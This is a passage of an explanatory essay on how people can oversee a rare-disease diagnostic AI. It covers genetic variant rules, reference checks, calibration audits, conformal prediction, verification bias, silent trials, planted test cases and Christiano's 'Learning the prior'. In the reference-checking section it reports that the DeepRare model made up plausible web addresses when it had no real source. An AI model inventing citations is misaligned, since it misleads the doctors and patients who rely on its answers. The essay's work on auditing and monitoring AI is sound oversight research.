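The rules sort variants into five classes, from benign to pathogenic, by combining evidence of different strengths. Some evidence concerns the variant itself, such as whether it cuts a protein short, but much of it comes from counting other people who have the variant. A variant with a frequency above 5% in the general population is normally classed as benign on that basis alone, while absence from the population is some evidence that a variant is harmful. Reviewers look up these frequencies in public databases such as gnomAD, which covers several hundred thousand people.

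This check can expose a wrong answer even if the reviewer has never seen the disease. Suppose a disease affects 1 in 100,000 people, and anyone with even one damaged copy of a gene develops it. The model's answer is a variant that 1 in 2,000 people in the database carry. There would then be 50 carriers for every patient, so the variant can't be the cause. The reviewer doesn't need the exact prevalence, because even a generous upper limit would rule the variant out. The argument is weaker when many carriers stay healthy, and a variant may look rare only because the database includes few people of the patient's ancestry.

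In 2018 Tavtigian and colleagues showed that the rules can be rewritten as a form of Bayes' theorem. Every variant starts with a 10% probability of being pathogenic, which acts like a base rate. A strong piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 18.7, and a moderate one has a ratio of about 4.3. A variant with one of each goes from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of about 9 to 1, or 90%, which is the threshold for "likely pathogenic". A variant that only just reaches the threshold therefore has about one chance in ten of being harmless. A reviewer who applies the rules relies on a starting probability and weights from a profession that has counted far more cases than any reviewer has.

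Even a harmful variant may have nothing to do with the patient's illness. AZoLifeSciences' *Genomic-First Approach Offers Potential for Earlier Diagnosis of Rare Disorders* (2025) reports that researchers at Geisinger, an American health system, searched 218,680 people's genomes for variants behind 2,701 rare genetic diseases. They found high-confidence variants in 2.5% of people, most of whom had no matching diagnosis on record. Some may have been ill without knowing the cause, but others may have been well.

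At that rate, a group of 376 people would include about nine carriers, whatever their illnesses. This doesn't mean that nine of the 18 diagnoses in Boston are coincidences, because earlier analysts had already looked for obvious variants in these patients, and the reviewers also required the variant to fit the symptoms. But the check depends heavily on judging that fit, which is its least mechanical part. Two variants in the neuromuscular group, in CDK13 and in Kyra's gene HSPB8, did not perfectly match the best-known disorders of those genes. OpenAI suggests the disorders may be broader than doctors have thought, and says more cases are needed to test this.

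### Checking the references

When no laboratory test can settle whether an answer is right, an overseer can still look up the model's sources. Zhao and colleagues had ten physicians specialising in rare diseases check DeepRare's references in 180 randomly chosen cases, with three physicians reviewing each case independently. On average, they judged 95.4% of the references accurate.

The abstract describes this result as 95.4% agreement with DeepRare's reasoning, but the physicians were judging its references. A reference counted as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to DeepRare's final diagnosis, which could be wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that DeepRare ranked the right disease first in about 57% of cases across the public datasets. If the 180 cases were typical, its leading diagnosis was wrong in about 77 of them, and most of the references for those 77 must still have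 been marked accurate.

Some of the failed references were links that led nowhere, because DeepRare had made up a plausible address when it had no real one. The rest were real sources that had nothing to do with the patient's true disease, because DeepRare had made the wrong diagnosis. Anyone can catch a dead link by clicking on it, but recognising an irrelevant source requires knowing, or at least suspecting, the true disease.

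A reference can also be sound when the model has weighed the finding badly. DeepRare may correctly cite a paper that reports antinuclear antibodies in patients with a certain disease, but the paper may not show how common they are in people without the disease. The overseer needs a different paper for that, which the model had no reason to cite. The physicians in the test judged only the references they were shown, so their score doesn't measure whether DeepRare left out papers with contrary evidence.

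References are more useful if the overseer reads them for numbers. A case series may state how many patients had each finding, which gives the one number in the likelihood ratio that an overseer without experience of the disease lacks. *Evidence Aggregator* describes a tool that can speed up this reading by finding papers on a gene and extracting the details of each case. The tool cut analysts' review time by 34%, but only about 80% of the details it extracted were accurate, so an analyst still has to check the paper before relying on any of them.

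A result from Boston shows that good references can justify investigating an answer without proving it. For a patient with the skin condition vitiligo, a heart defect and high blood pressure in the lungs, the model's proposed cause was a small deletion in a gene called S1PR1. Brownstein's first reaction was "What? No." But the model had found a paper from about 2000 that linked the gene to vitiligo, along with several others that together traced a pathway. Brownstein says that people searching the literature tire by about the fourth page of results, while the model had gone on to the thirtieth. The team found the sources convincing enough to start a research project, but did not count the case among the 18 diagnoses because nobody has yet shown by experiment that the deletion causes vitiligo.

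### What it costs to follow up a flag

ThinkRare gives doctors less to check than the Boston model does. It applies expert-written rules to children's records and flags a child without specifying which disease the child may have. Doctors can check a flag only by having a specialist assess the child and, usually, by having the child's genome sequenced.

By February 2026, doctors had referred 41 flagged children for genetic testing, and 70% of those with results had a rare disease (CHEO Research Institute, 2026). An earlier account, the University of Ottawa's *World-first AI algorithm at CHEO speeds rare-disease diagnoses for kids*, gives 71%, whereas about a third of patients referred in the usual way are diagnosed. At those rates, each diagnosis requires testing about 1.4 children instead of three.

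The 70% diagnostic rate may not apply to all flagged patients, however. According to the same account, ThinkRare flags about five to ten patients a month, or 60 to 120 a year, well above the 41 referrals. Some of the other patients may be waiting for an appointment, but clinicians have probably decided against referring many of them after reading their charts. If so, the clinicians' screening accounts for part of the 70%, and the rate doesn't reflect the time they spend on it.

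A high success rate can also mean that a tool is very selective. The University of Ottawa says that 1 to 3% of children have a rare genetic disorder, which would be 3,000 to 9,000 of the roughly 300,000 children whose charts ThinkRare scans. Many of them must already have a diagnosis, and ThinkRare has led to 21 new ones. The hospital could find more by relaxing the rules, but more of the tests would then come back negative. Even very strong evidence from health records can leave a rare disease unlikely, so a test is still needed. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* examined 42 algorithms that search records for 34 rare diseases. If a flag from such an algorithm had a likelihood ratio of 1,200, it would raise the probability of a disease that affects 1 in 100,000 people to only about 1.2%.

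Sequencing can also reveal things nobody was looking for. Beggs recalled a sick child whose genome contained a variant, inherited from the mother, that raises the risk of breast cancer. The mother was a nurse whose mother, sister and aunt had all had the disease, and the result explained this family history. Another family might have preferred not to know. Either way, someone has to explain the result and arrange any follow-up.

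### Where confirmatory tests stop

Some diseases have no decisive test. Doctors diagnose Behçet's disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, from mouth ulcers and a list of other signs, none of which is unique to it. If a model proposes such a disease, the overseer can check that the patient has the signs, but the diagnosis still depends on how often those signs occur together in people with and without the disease. The psychologist Aranzazu Viñas told Spichak that AI's errors may be harder to detect in rare diseases, because people learn less well from poor and uncertain evidence.

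Genetic tests often find a variant that nobody can interpret. The ACMG/AMP rules put a variant in the middle category, "uncertain significance", when the evidence is too thin or conflicting. Sequencing the gene again would only confirm that the variant is there. Testing relatives can sometimes help, for example if a healthy parent carries the same variant. A test of the patient's RNA may also show whether the variant disrupts the gene. Otherwise the doctor has to wait for more patients with the variant to appear, which may take decades for the rarest diseases.

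The Boston study excluded these variants from its diagnoses, while *Diagnostic Yield of Comprehensive Reanalysis After Nondiagnostic Short-Read Genome Sequencing*, a study of infants with epilepsy, included those its researchers considered diagnostic. A model could therefore appear to solve more cases in one study than in another only because the reviewers accepted weaker proof.

A negative result is usually less conclusive than a positive one. In *Long-read genome sequencing and variant reanalysis increase diagnostic yield in neurodevelopmental disorders* (2024), long-read sequencing added diagnoses in 7 of 96 cases that standard sequencing had left unsolved. The variants were visible in the older data once the researchers knew where to look, but software had missed them, measured them wrongly or filtered them out. A doctor who rejected a model's proposed diagnosis because the standard test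 was negative could have rejected a correct one.

Other tests are decisive but dangerous or expensive, and the base rate then returns at an earlier point, in the decision whether to test. Let p be the probability of the disease, B the benefit of finding it and C the harm and cost of the test. If the test is decisive, it is worth doing when

p > C ÷ B

Beggs puts the cost of sequencing a genome at under $1,000, and drawing blood does little harm, so a small probability of disease is enough to justify sequencing. If the test is instead an organ biopsy whose risks are a third as bad as missing the disease, the probability has to exceed 33%. In the fifty-fold disagreement, the model's 83% would justify the biopsy and the overseer's 9% would not. The biopsy can't be used to settle their disagreement about whether to do it.

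Finally, laboratory tests can rule out wrong candidates but cannot find a diagnosis that nobody has proposed, and 358 of the 376 Boston cases remained undiagnosed. Some of those patients may not have a single-gene disease, which is especially likely among the 200 children who died suddenly. In others, the model may have missed the right variant, or the variant may be of a type the researchers did not systematically examine, such as a repeated sequence or a change present in only some of the patient's cells. The reviewers could not tell which of these explanations applied to a given case.

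## Checking many answers by their outcomes

A laboratory test can confirm a single diagnosis, but a hospital that relies on a model also needs to know how often the model is right. In an outcome audit, someone compares many of the model's past answers with the diagnoses that doctors eventually confirmed. The auditor needs only a list of the confirmed diagnoses and a record of each answer and its stated confidence, made before anyone knew the outcome. The auditor doesn't need medical knowledge, but a doctor must decide beforehand what counts as a correct answer, since one disease may have several names.

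### Calibration tables and the Brier score

Suppose a model has given 200 diagnoses at three levels of confidence, and the auditor now knows how all of them turned out.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 60% | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| 20% | 40 | 8 | 20% |

This calibration table shows that the model is overconfident when its stated confidence is 90%. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because the 95% Wilson interval for 80 right answers out of 100 runs from about 71% to 87%. The perfect match in the bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the interval for 8 out of 40 runs from about 11% to 35%. Until the developer corrects the model, doctors can read its 90% as 80%.

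The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, turns the whole record into one number:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of answers, pᵢ is the stated probability that answer i is right, and oᵢ is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A right answer given at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The top row adds 80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81, or 17. The other rows add 14.4 and 6.4, so the score is 37.8 ÷ 200, or 0.189.

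If the model had said 80% instead of 90%, its score would have been 0.184. If it had given every answer a confidence of 62%, its overall share of right answers, it would have been perfectly calibrated but scored 0.236, because its confidence would not have helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score rewards calibration and discrimination together in a single number, so an auditor still needs the table to see which answers to distrust.

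### Systems in daily use

A good calibration table can go out of date even if nobody changes the model. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. The table compares their results before deployment with those from the seventh month onward. The area under the curve measures only how well a system ranks patients. The calibration slope should be 1, and a lower figure means the system's probabilities are too extreme.

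| System | Area under the curve | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A: sudden deterioration | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 |
| C: diagnostic support | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 |
| D: risk estimated from scans | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 |

If a system's calibration slope is 0.71 and it has no other error, outcomes it rates as 90% likely happen about 83% of the time. In Systems A and B, calibration worsened before ranking did. During the first six months, their slopes fell to 0.88 and 0.86, while the area under the curve, which measures ranking, fell by only 0.01 in each. A hospital that tracked only ranking would have noticed the problem late.

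In the four unnamed systems, the decline in calibration was more strongly associated with missing and late input data than with changes in the patients. This doesn't prove that missing data caused the decline. But an auditor can count missing inputs on the same day, whereas confirmed diagnoses for System C took two to eight weeks to arrive. The equivalent for DeepRare would be counting the findings it drops because they match no standard term. Such an early signal would be especially useful for rare diseases, where confirmation can take years and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

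Many hospitals check more closely that their AI systems are running than that the answers are right. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it built, which run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff mainly track usage, technical failures and changes in the incoming images. They found that two algorithms had stopped running, one because someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan. For three algorithms that outline organs, staff also keep the outlines that people have corrected, which show how far off the algorithm was.

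Other hospitals do less. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of American hospitals, only 58.1% of which monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Evidence that a system helps patients is even rarer. HealthDay (2026) reports an analysis which found that researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration.

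*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a large, careful audit of a Google system that had screened more than 600,000 people for eye damage caused by diabetes. About once a quarter, the researchers, some of them from Google, drew images at random from everything the system had processed, and three ophthalmologists graded each one. Among 4,537 patients from the system's largest user, sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. The positive predictive value was only 50.7%, because severe disease affected just 3.7% of those with usable images. The system graded four severe cases as moderate, which still led to referral.

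In the audit, the researchers kept only images on which all three graders agreed, a weakness that matters for harder diagnoses because it may have excluded some of the cases in which the system was most likely to be wrong.

### Why rarity defeats a local audit

Even an audit of 4,537 people in India included only 146 with severe disease, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 92.6% to 99.2%. If a disease affects 1 in 100,000 people, a random sample of the same size would contain an average of 0.05 patients who have it.

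A hospital could instead look for every such patient it has. If it serves 500,000 people, there are about five. Suppose the model diagnoses all five correctly. A model that was wrong 45% of the time would still do this about 5% of the time (0.55⁵), so the hospital can't rule out an error rate that high. Waiting another year would add few patients, because these five are all the people living with the disease, not the number who develop it each year.

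After a model gives n correct answers in a row, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3 ÷ n. For Kyra's disease, the higher of the two counts of patients ever recorded is 60, and twelve hospitals of the same size would have to combine their records to collect that many. If a model diagnosed all 60 correctly, the limit would be 3 ÷ 60, so an auditor could conclude only that its error rate for the disease was probably below 5%.

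### Auditing groups of diseases

Auditing many rare diseases together provides more cases, but the combined result can hide diseases that the model never recognises. If a hospital has five patients with each of 20 muscle diseases, it has 100 cases, which is enough for a useful calibration table. Suppose the model gets 90 of them right. It might be right about 90% of the time for every disease, or it might always recognise 18 of the diseases and never recognise the other two. An auditor who sees five misses out of five for one disease should suspect a problem with that disease, but with only one patient per disease, the auditor couldn't see such a pattern.

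Partial pooling is a compromise between judging each disease alone and using one average for all of them. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, describe methods based on this formula:

estimate = γ × (the disease's own result) + (1 − γ) × (the group's result)

γ = σ² ÷ (σ² + d)

Here σ² measures how much the model's true accuracy varies between diseases, and d measures how uncertain the result for this disease is. When the disease has fewer cases, d is larger and the estimate relies more on the group.

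Suppose the model is right about 80% of cases in the group, and its true accuracy typically differs by 10 percentage points between diseases. For one disease, it has diagnosed two of five patients correctly. Then σ² is 0.1², or 0.01, and d is about 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 5, or 0.032. This makes γ about 0.24, so the model's estimated accuracy for that disease is 0.24 × 40% + 0.76 × 80%, or about 70%. If it had diagnosed 40 of 100 patients correctly, γ would be about 0.86 and the estimate about 46%.

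Kawano and colleagues tested partial pooling on two datasets for which they knew every true result: a set of benchmark questions and conversations with deployed AI systems. On average, it gave more accurate estimates than using each category's own data alone. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) reports the same advantage for a similar method.

For a particular disease, though, partial pooling can hide the poor accuracy an auditor is looking for. If the model is right only 40% of the time for the disease with five patients, the estimate of 70% is 30 percentage points too high. And if small categories differ from large ones in the same direction, partial pooling can be wrong about nearly all the small ones.

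George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, examined the death rates after heart attacks that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, published online for each hospital. Some hospitals treated only a few such patients a year, so Medicare's statistical model pulled their rates towards the national average of about 15%. This made small hospitals look ordinary, although their patients died more often, even after allowing for how ill they were.

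Nobody could have seen this from one small hospital's results, but small hospitals together had plenty of patients. George and colleagues recommend adding up the predictions for such a group and comparing the total with what happened. They also changed the model to account for hospital size, among other things, so that it no longer pulled small hospitals towards the average of all hospitals.

An auditor of a diagnostic model can do the same with rare diseases. Suppose partial pooling suggests 80% accuracy for each of 50 diseases with two patients apiece. The model should have diagnosed about 80 of the 100 patients correctly. If it diagnosed only 60 correctly, the auditor has compared these diseases with the wrong group, and should pull their estimates towards the average for equally rare diseases instead.

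### Sets of diagnoses with a guaranteed hit rate

An audit can also change what the model reports. In conformal prediction, the software gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of one. It uses past confirmed cases to make the set large enough to include the right diagnosis in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%.

Suppose a hospital has 99 confirmed cases that the model did not learn from. For each case, the hospital calculates a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 95th as the threshold. If that score is 0.98, every future set will include all diagnoses that the model gives a probability of at least 2%.

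If the next patient comes from the same population as the other 99, that patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of falling within the first 95 places, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. This guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated, although an overconfident model produces larger sets. But it fails if the population changes, for example if a family practice uses a threshold from a referral centre. It also can't cover a disease missing from the model's list of possible answers.

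The guarantee applies to the average over all patients, so it may not hold for those with rare diseases. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, tested the method on a large collection of photographs with a target of 90%. The sets contained the right label for 89.8% of photographs overall, but for 99.2% of flamingos and only 50.8% of water jugs. The paper also describes a hypothetical system for head scans that reaches its target by always offering "normal" and "concussion" and never including bleeding in the brain. The overall rate is an average weighted by how common each class is, so frequent classes dominate it (*Predicted Class Correction*, 2026).

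A hospital could set a separate threshold for each disease, using only confirmed cases of that disease. Each disease then gets its own guarantee, but only if it has enough cases. For a permitted miss rate of 5%, the threshold for a disease with n cases is the score in position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up, counting from the lowest score. With 19 cases, that is the highest score. With 18 cases, the position is 18.05, which rounds up to 19, so there is no score to use as the threshold. In general, the method needs at least 1/α − 1 cases, where α is the permitted miss rate.

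Without a threshold for a disease, the only way to keep the promise is to include that disease in every patient's set. One extra diagnosis would do little harm, but most rare diseases lack a threshold. RareArena, the collection of published cases described earlier, has about 11 cases per disease. If each of its 4,597 diseases had exactly 11, every set would contain all of them and be useless.

A target of 90% needs only nine cases, but with so few the guarantee is less reliable than it sounds. It holds on average over all the sets of cases a hospital might have collected, so the true rate with the one set it has may be lower. Ding and colleagues calculate that with ten cases there is about an 11% chance that the true rate for the disease is below 80%.

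*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes an unavoidable trade-off between short sets and good coverage of rare classes. Several methods aim for something in between:

- Ding and colleagues combine classes on which the model's scores behave alike, which need not be classes that resemble each other, and give each cluster one threshold. This often worked better than either extreme on four image collections. Classes with too few cases to place in a cluster get the overall threshold, so the rarest diseases would gain little.
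- *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) guarantees an average in which each class can count equally, however rare it is. Even so, a system could reach 95% by always including 95 of 100 diseases when they are present and never including the other five.
- *Predicted Class Correction* gives a class its own threshold even when it has no confirmed cases left for calibration, but the guarantee still covers only all patients together.

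For a disease with few known patients, no method can produce both a short list and a guarantee specific to that disease. An overseer who sees "95% guaranteed" should ask which patients the 95% covers.

### When doctors test only the answers they accept

All these methods assume that the auditor has a fair sample of outcomes. In practice, doctors order a test when they find a diagnosis plausible, so the answers they reject may never get one. The result is verification bias. In this invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers and doctors accept 600 of them:

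| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and tested | 540 | 60 | 90% |
| Rejected and not tested | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| All answers | 700 | 300 | 70% |

The auditor sees only the top row and reports an accuracy of 90%, but the true accuracy is 70%. The audit also makes the doctors look better than they were. They relied on the model too little, rejecting 160 correct diagnoses, but no test showed that these rejections were wrong.

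A similar bias affects systems that flag patients. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, if only patients with a positive result get the definitive test, sensitivity looks too high and specificity too low. In a well-known study of lung scans for blood clots, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, calls verification bias the studies' main limitation. By one of its counts, only seven studies checked a cancer registry for women whose screening result had been negative.

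The remedy is to test a random sample of the rejected answers. If the hospital in the example tests 40 of its 400 rejected answers, it should find that about 16 are right. Each tested answer represents ten, so the hospital can estimate that 160 of the rejected answers were right and that overall accuracy was (540 + 160) ÷ 1,000, or 70%. With so few tests, the true figure could be from about 65% to 76%, but that range is narrow enough to show that overall accuracy was below 90%.

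The cases to check have to be chosen at random. Using conversations that people had rated for satisfaction, Kawano and colleagues deliberately sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The resulting estimate was wrong, and collecting more ratings only narrowed the margin of error around it. An audit based on complaints, or on cases that a doctor happened to find interesting, would have the same problem.

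Statistical corrections can't replace these tests when missed cases are rare. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated a screening study and varied only the number of missed cases that testing had uncovered, from zero to four. The corrected area under the curve ranged from 0.550, barely better than chance, to 0.852. When few patients with negative results get the definitive test, each missed case it finds represents many untested people, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate greatly.

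Random testing is easy to justify for a blood test, but not for a biopsy with serious risks. When the test is dangerous, the hospital can instead follow a random sample of patients for longer or ask independent specialists to review their cases. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes an inexpensive version for systems that work without a radiologist, in which radiologists would reread a random selection of the X-rays that the AI had called normal.

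### Unconfirmed diagnoses in the pool

Untested diagnoses can also end up in the data that trains the next model. Suppose 20% of patients with certain symptoms have a rare disease, and a model recognises four fifths of those cases and gives the rest a common diagnosis. If doctors accept all its answers without testing them, the records will show the rare disease in only 16% of patients with those symptoms. If each new model learns from those records and the recorded share falls by another fifth each time, it will be about 8% after four rounds, though the true share is still 20%. An audit that treats the recorded diagnosis as the truth won't detect this, because it compares the model with its own earlier answers.

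*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an extreme form of this process. The researchers trained models on real medical text, then trained a fresh copy of the same starting model only on its predecessor's output, and repeated this for four rounds. In one experiment, the models wrote reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays. The share of reports with "no acute findings" despite serious disease rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. In another experiment, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports by the fourth round, while the most common diagnoses remained.

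Ordinary checks could have missed the damage because the models became more confident about text like their own while getting much worse at predicting real clinical notes. An auditor therefore needs test cases that no model has written or labelled.

The models were small or old, including GPT-2 from 2019, and real records will never consist only of AI output, so the experiment doesn't show how fast a hospital's records would deteriorate. It does suggest that real data would help. Mixing it in slowed the decline, and adding more slowed it further, whereas adding more AI-written text did not prevent it. Hospitals could also label each diagnosis in their records as confirmed by a test, accepted by a doctor without one, or only proposed by a model. Developers could then train on the confirmed cases, and auditors could withhold some of them from training.

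### Silent trials and planted cases

In a silent trial, a model analyses real patients as they arrive, but their doctors can't see its answers. The model therefore can't influence which tests the doctors order or what they write in the notes. Doctors still won't test for diseases they don't suspect, so the hospital needs to follow up a random sample of the cases in which they and the model disagree. The hospital also has to decide in advance which findings are urgent enough to tell the doctors about during the trial.

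*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its area under the curve was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The model was flagging every kidney, which gave it a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so a check for missed cases alone would have found no errors.

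The researchers first suspected that the new patients were younger and more often had the problem on the right side. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the image format. The original images were JPEG files, and many of the new ones had never been saved as JPEGs. After the researchers converted them, the figure rose to 0.85. A retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial, or 0.92 when it used only the images. An auditor who knew nothing about kidneys could have detected the failure but not explained it.

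Silent trials are still uncommon, and many are incomplete. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 between 2015 and 2025. Most reported standard measures of accuracy, but far fewer described checking the model's answers against what was clinically true of the patients. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the review team warns that there is little guidance on how to run such trials.

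Once doctors can see the model's answers, an auditor can test the model by planting cases whose diagnoses are already known. Airports test their X-ray screeners this way, by adding fake weapons to images of real bags. A hospital with only five patients who have a certain disease could borrow 60 solved cases from other hospitals and mix them into the model's ordinary work. The model must not have already learned from these cases, which rules out most published case reports.

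Planted cases can test the reviewers too. If the auditor slips 20 wrong answers into a doctor's list and the doctor catches 12, the doctor's true detection rate is probably between 39% and 78%. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. The software has to reveal each planted answer as soon as the doctor responds, so that the wrong answer never reaches a patient's record.

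Planted cases can show how often a model misses a disease, but not what share of its positive answers are right, because the auditor chose how many patients with the disease to include. Like the solved cases in the Boston study, they may also make a model look more accurate than it is on patients who are still undiagnosed.

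## Passing the model's knowledge to its overseers

An audit may show that 80% of a model's diagnoses are correct, but reading it doesn't make a doctor better at judging the next diagnosis. If the model's advantage comes from cases the doctor hasn't seen, the most direct remedy is to teach the doctor what the model learned from them. One proposal is to have software write that knowledge down in a form people can use.

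### Learning the prior

In *Learning the prior*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020) starts from an easy case. If a hospital had only a few hundred past patients, it could pay a doctor to study them all and then judge the new ones. If there were too many new patients, the doctor could judge a random sample, and a neural network could learn to imitate those judgments and handle the rest. Because the sample was random, the network would only have to judge the kinds of patient it was trained on, and the doctor would still be the one drawing lessons from past patients.

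This fails when there are millions of past cases, because no doctor can study them. Christiano's answer is to search for a text, z, that contains what a person would have learned from them. The method, which researchers also call imitative generalisation, works like this:

1. Software proposes a text, at first perhaps a few pages long.
2. People judge how plausible the text is in itself.
3. People assume that the text is true and use it to predict the known cases, one at a time.
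4. The software revises the text to raise its score, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
5. People use the best text to judge a random sample of new cases, and a network learns to imitate them on the rest.

The score is

log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Here x is what the hospital knew about a past patient, and y is the correct diagnosis. Prior(z) is how plausible people find the text z, and P(y | x, z) is the probability a person would give to the correct diagnosis if they assumed the text was true. Adding logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the score applies Bayes' theorem to whole texts. Asking people about every draft and every patient would take too long, so networks also learn to imitate their answers in steps 2 and 3.

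### A worked example

The overseer in the earlier example thought that a disease affected 1 in 201 comparable patients when it really affected 1 in 5. Suppose the hospital has records of 100 such patients, 20 of whom had the disease. A blood marker was high in 18 of those 20 and in 8 of the other 80. By coincidence, the 26 patients with a high marker were the only ones whose referral letters arrived as scans.

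The table compares four texts, using natural logarithms. The overseer finds "1 in 5" 100 times less plausible than "1 in 201". Adding the claim about the marker makes the text 1,000 times less plausible than "1 in 201", and adding the claim about scanned letters makes it a million times less plausible.

| What the text says | Plausibility | Fit to the 100 cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease affects 1 in 201 | 0 | −106 | −106 |
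| It affects 1 in 5 | −5 | −50 | −55 |
| It affects 1 in 5, and the marker is high in 90% of them and 10% of others | −7 | −25 | −32 |
| It affects 1 in 5, and the letter is a scan for 90% of them and 10% of others | −14 | −25 | −39 |

The overseer's original belief is the most plausible text but has the worst score, because it predicts the known cases badly. The text about the marker and the text about the letters fit those cases equally well, and only the overseer's sense of what could matter in medicine distinguishes them. A network trained directly on the records might have learned to rely on the scans, and would then fail at a hospital that scans every letter.

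With the winning text, the overseer can estimate a new patient's chance of having the disease without having to study the 100 patients together. For a patient with a high marker, the overseer multiplies odds of 1 to 4 by 9, which gives a 69% chance. A text can also include uncertainty, for example by giving a range for a frequency based on only a few patients.

The method is much weaker when the pool is small. If the hospital had only five past patients, one of whom had the disease, "1 in 201" would score −5.3 and "1 in 5" would score −7.1. The mistaken belief would score higher because five cases aren't enough to outweigh it. For a disease with a few dozen known patients, the result therefore depends heavily on how sensible people's first guesses are.

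### Objections to the method

A text that contained everything a model knows might be too long to read, but a useful version for rare diseases need not be. Listing a base rate and the frequencies of 20 findings for each of 7,000 diseases would take 147,000 numbers, or about 300 pages at 500 numbers a page. A doctor would need only a few entries at a time, and reference works such as Orphanet already contain some of them. But some findings tend to occur together, and recording how often each of the 190 possible pairs does so for every disease would add 1.3 million numbers. Some of what a model has learned, such as how a face or a way of walking looks, may be impossible to put into words.

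Christiano suggests that z could be as large as a library if two models debated what it implies for a case and quoted short passages to a human judge. He is less hopeful in later comments on the proposal, where he expects z to be about as large as the network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and says the task is "maybe in some sense just a reframing of the original problem". Even a readable text might not make its reader as good as someone who had practised on the cases for years.

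People may also judge plausibility badly, like the doctors who answered 95% when the right answer was 2%. This did little harm in the worked example, because "1 in 201" and "1 in 5" differed by 5 in plausibility and by 56 in fit. Long texts are harder to rate. If a text makes 1,000 independent statements and each is 99% certain, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.004%, and nobody has useful intuitions about such numbers. Christiano thinks people may find it easier to say how much more plausible one text is than another. They could compare two drafts that differ in a single statement. He treats people's judgments as reasonable while working on the technical problems, and leaves errors in those judgments for later.

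An explanation may also fail to match a model's actual reasoning. One commenter asked Christiano what would stop the network from storing useful facts internally instead of putting them in the text. He replied that the network learns only to predict what a person would say after reading z, so a fact about the patients improves the score only if it is in z. This answer works as long as the hospital uses the people, or the network that imitates them, to make the diagnoses. If it keeps using the original model and treats z as an account of that model's reasoning, z could be wrong about the reasoning even if it is accurate about the disease.

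The imitating network could also behave well on every case people check and still give a disastrous answer on very rare occasions. Christiano accepts this and says the method limits only how bad the answers are on average.

Nobody appears to have tested the full method in the six years since, but a hospital could test a simple version. A language model could write a short guide to a group of diseases from half of the confirmed cases, and doctors could then diagnose the other half, some with the guide and some without. If doctors scored 55% without the guide and 62% with it, and the model scored 64%, the guide would have closed seven of the nine percentage points between the doctors and the model.

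### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The closest experiment comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not, and to teach them to four of the world's best players.

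The researchers looked for each idea as a direction in AlphaZero's internal network activity that went with a certain kind of plan. They kept an idea only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and if another program that lacked the idea could learn it from examples. They then made puzzles from the chess positions in which the idea mattered most.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles on three or four ideas without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of its calculations. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

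| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

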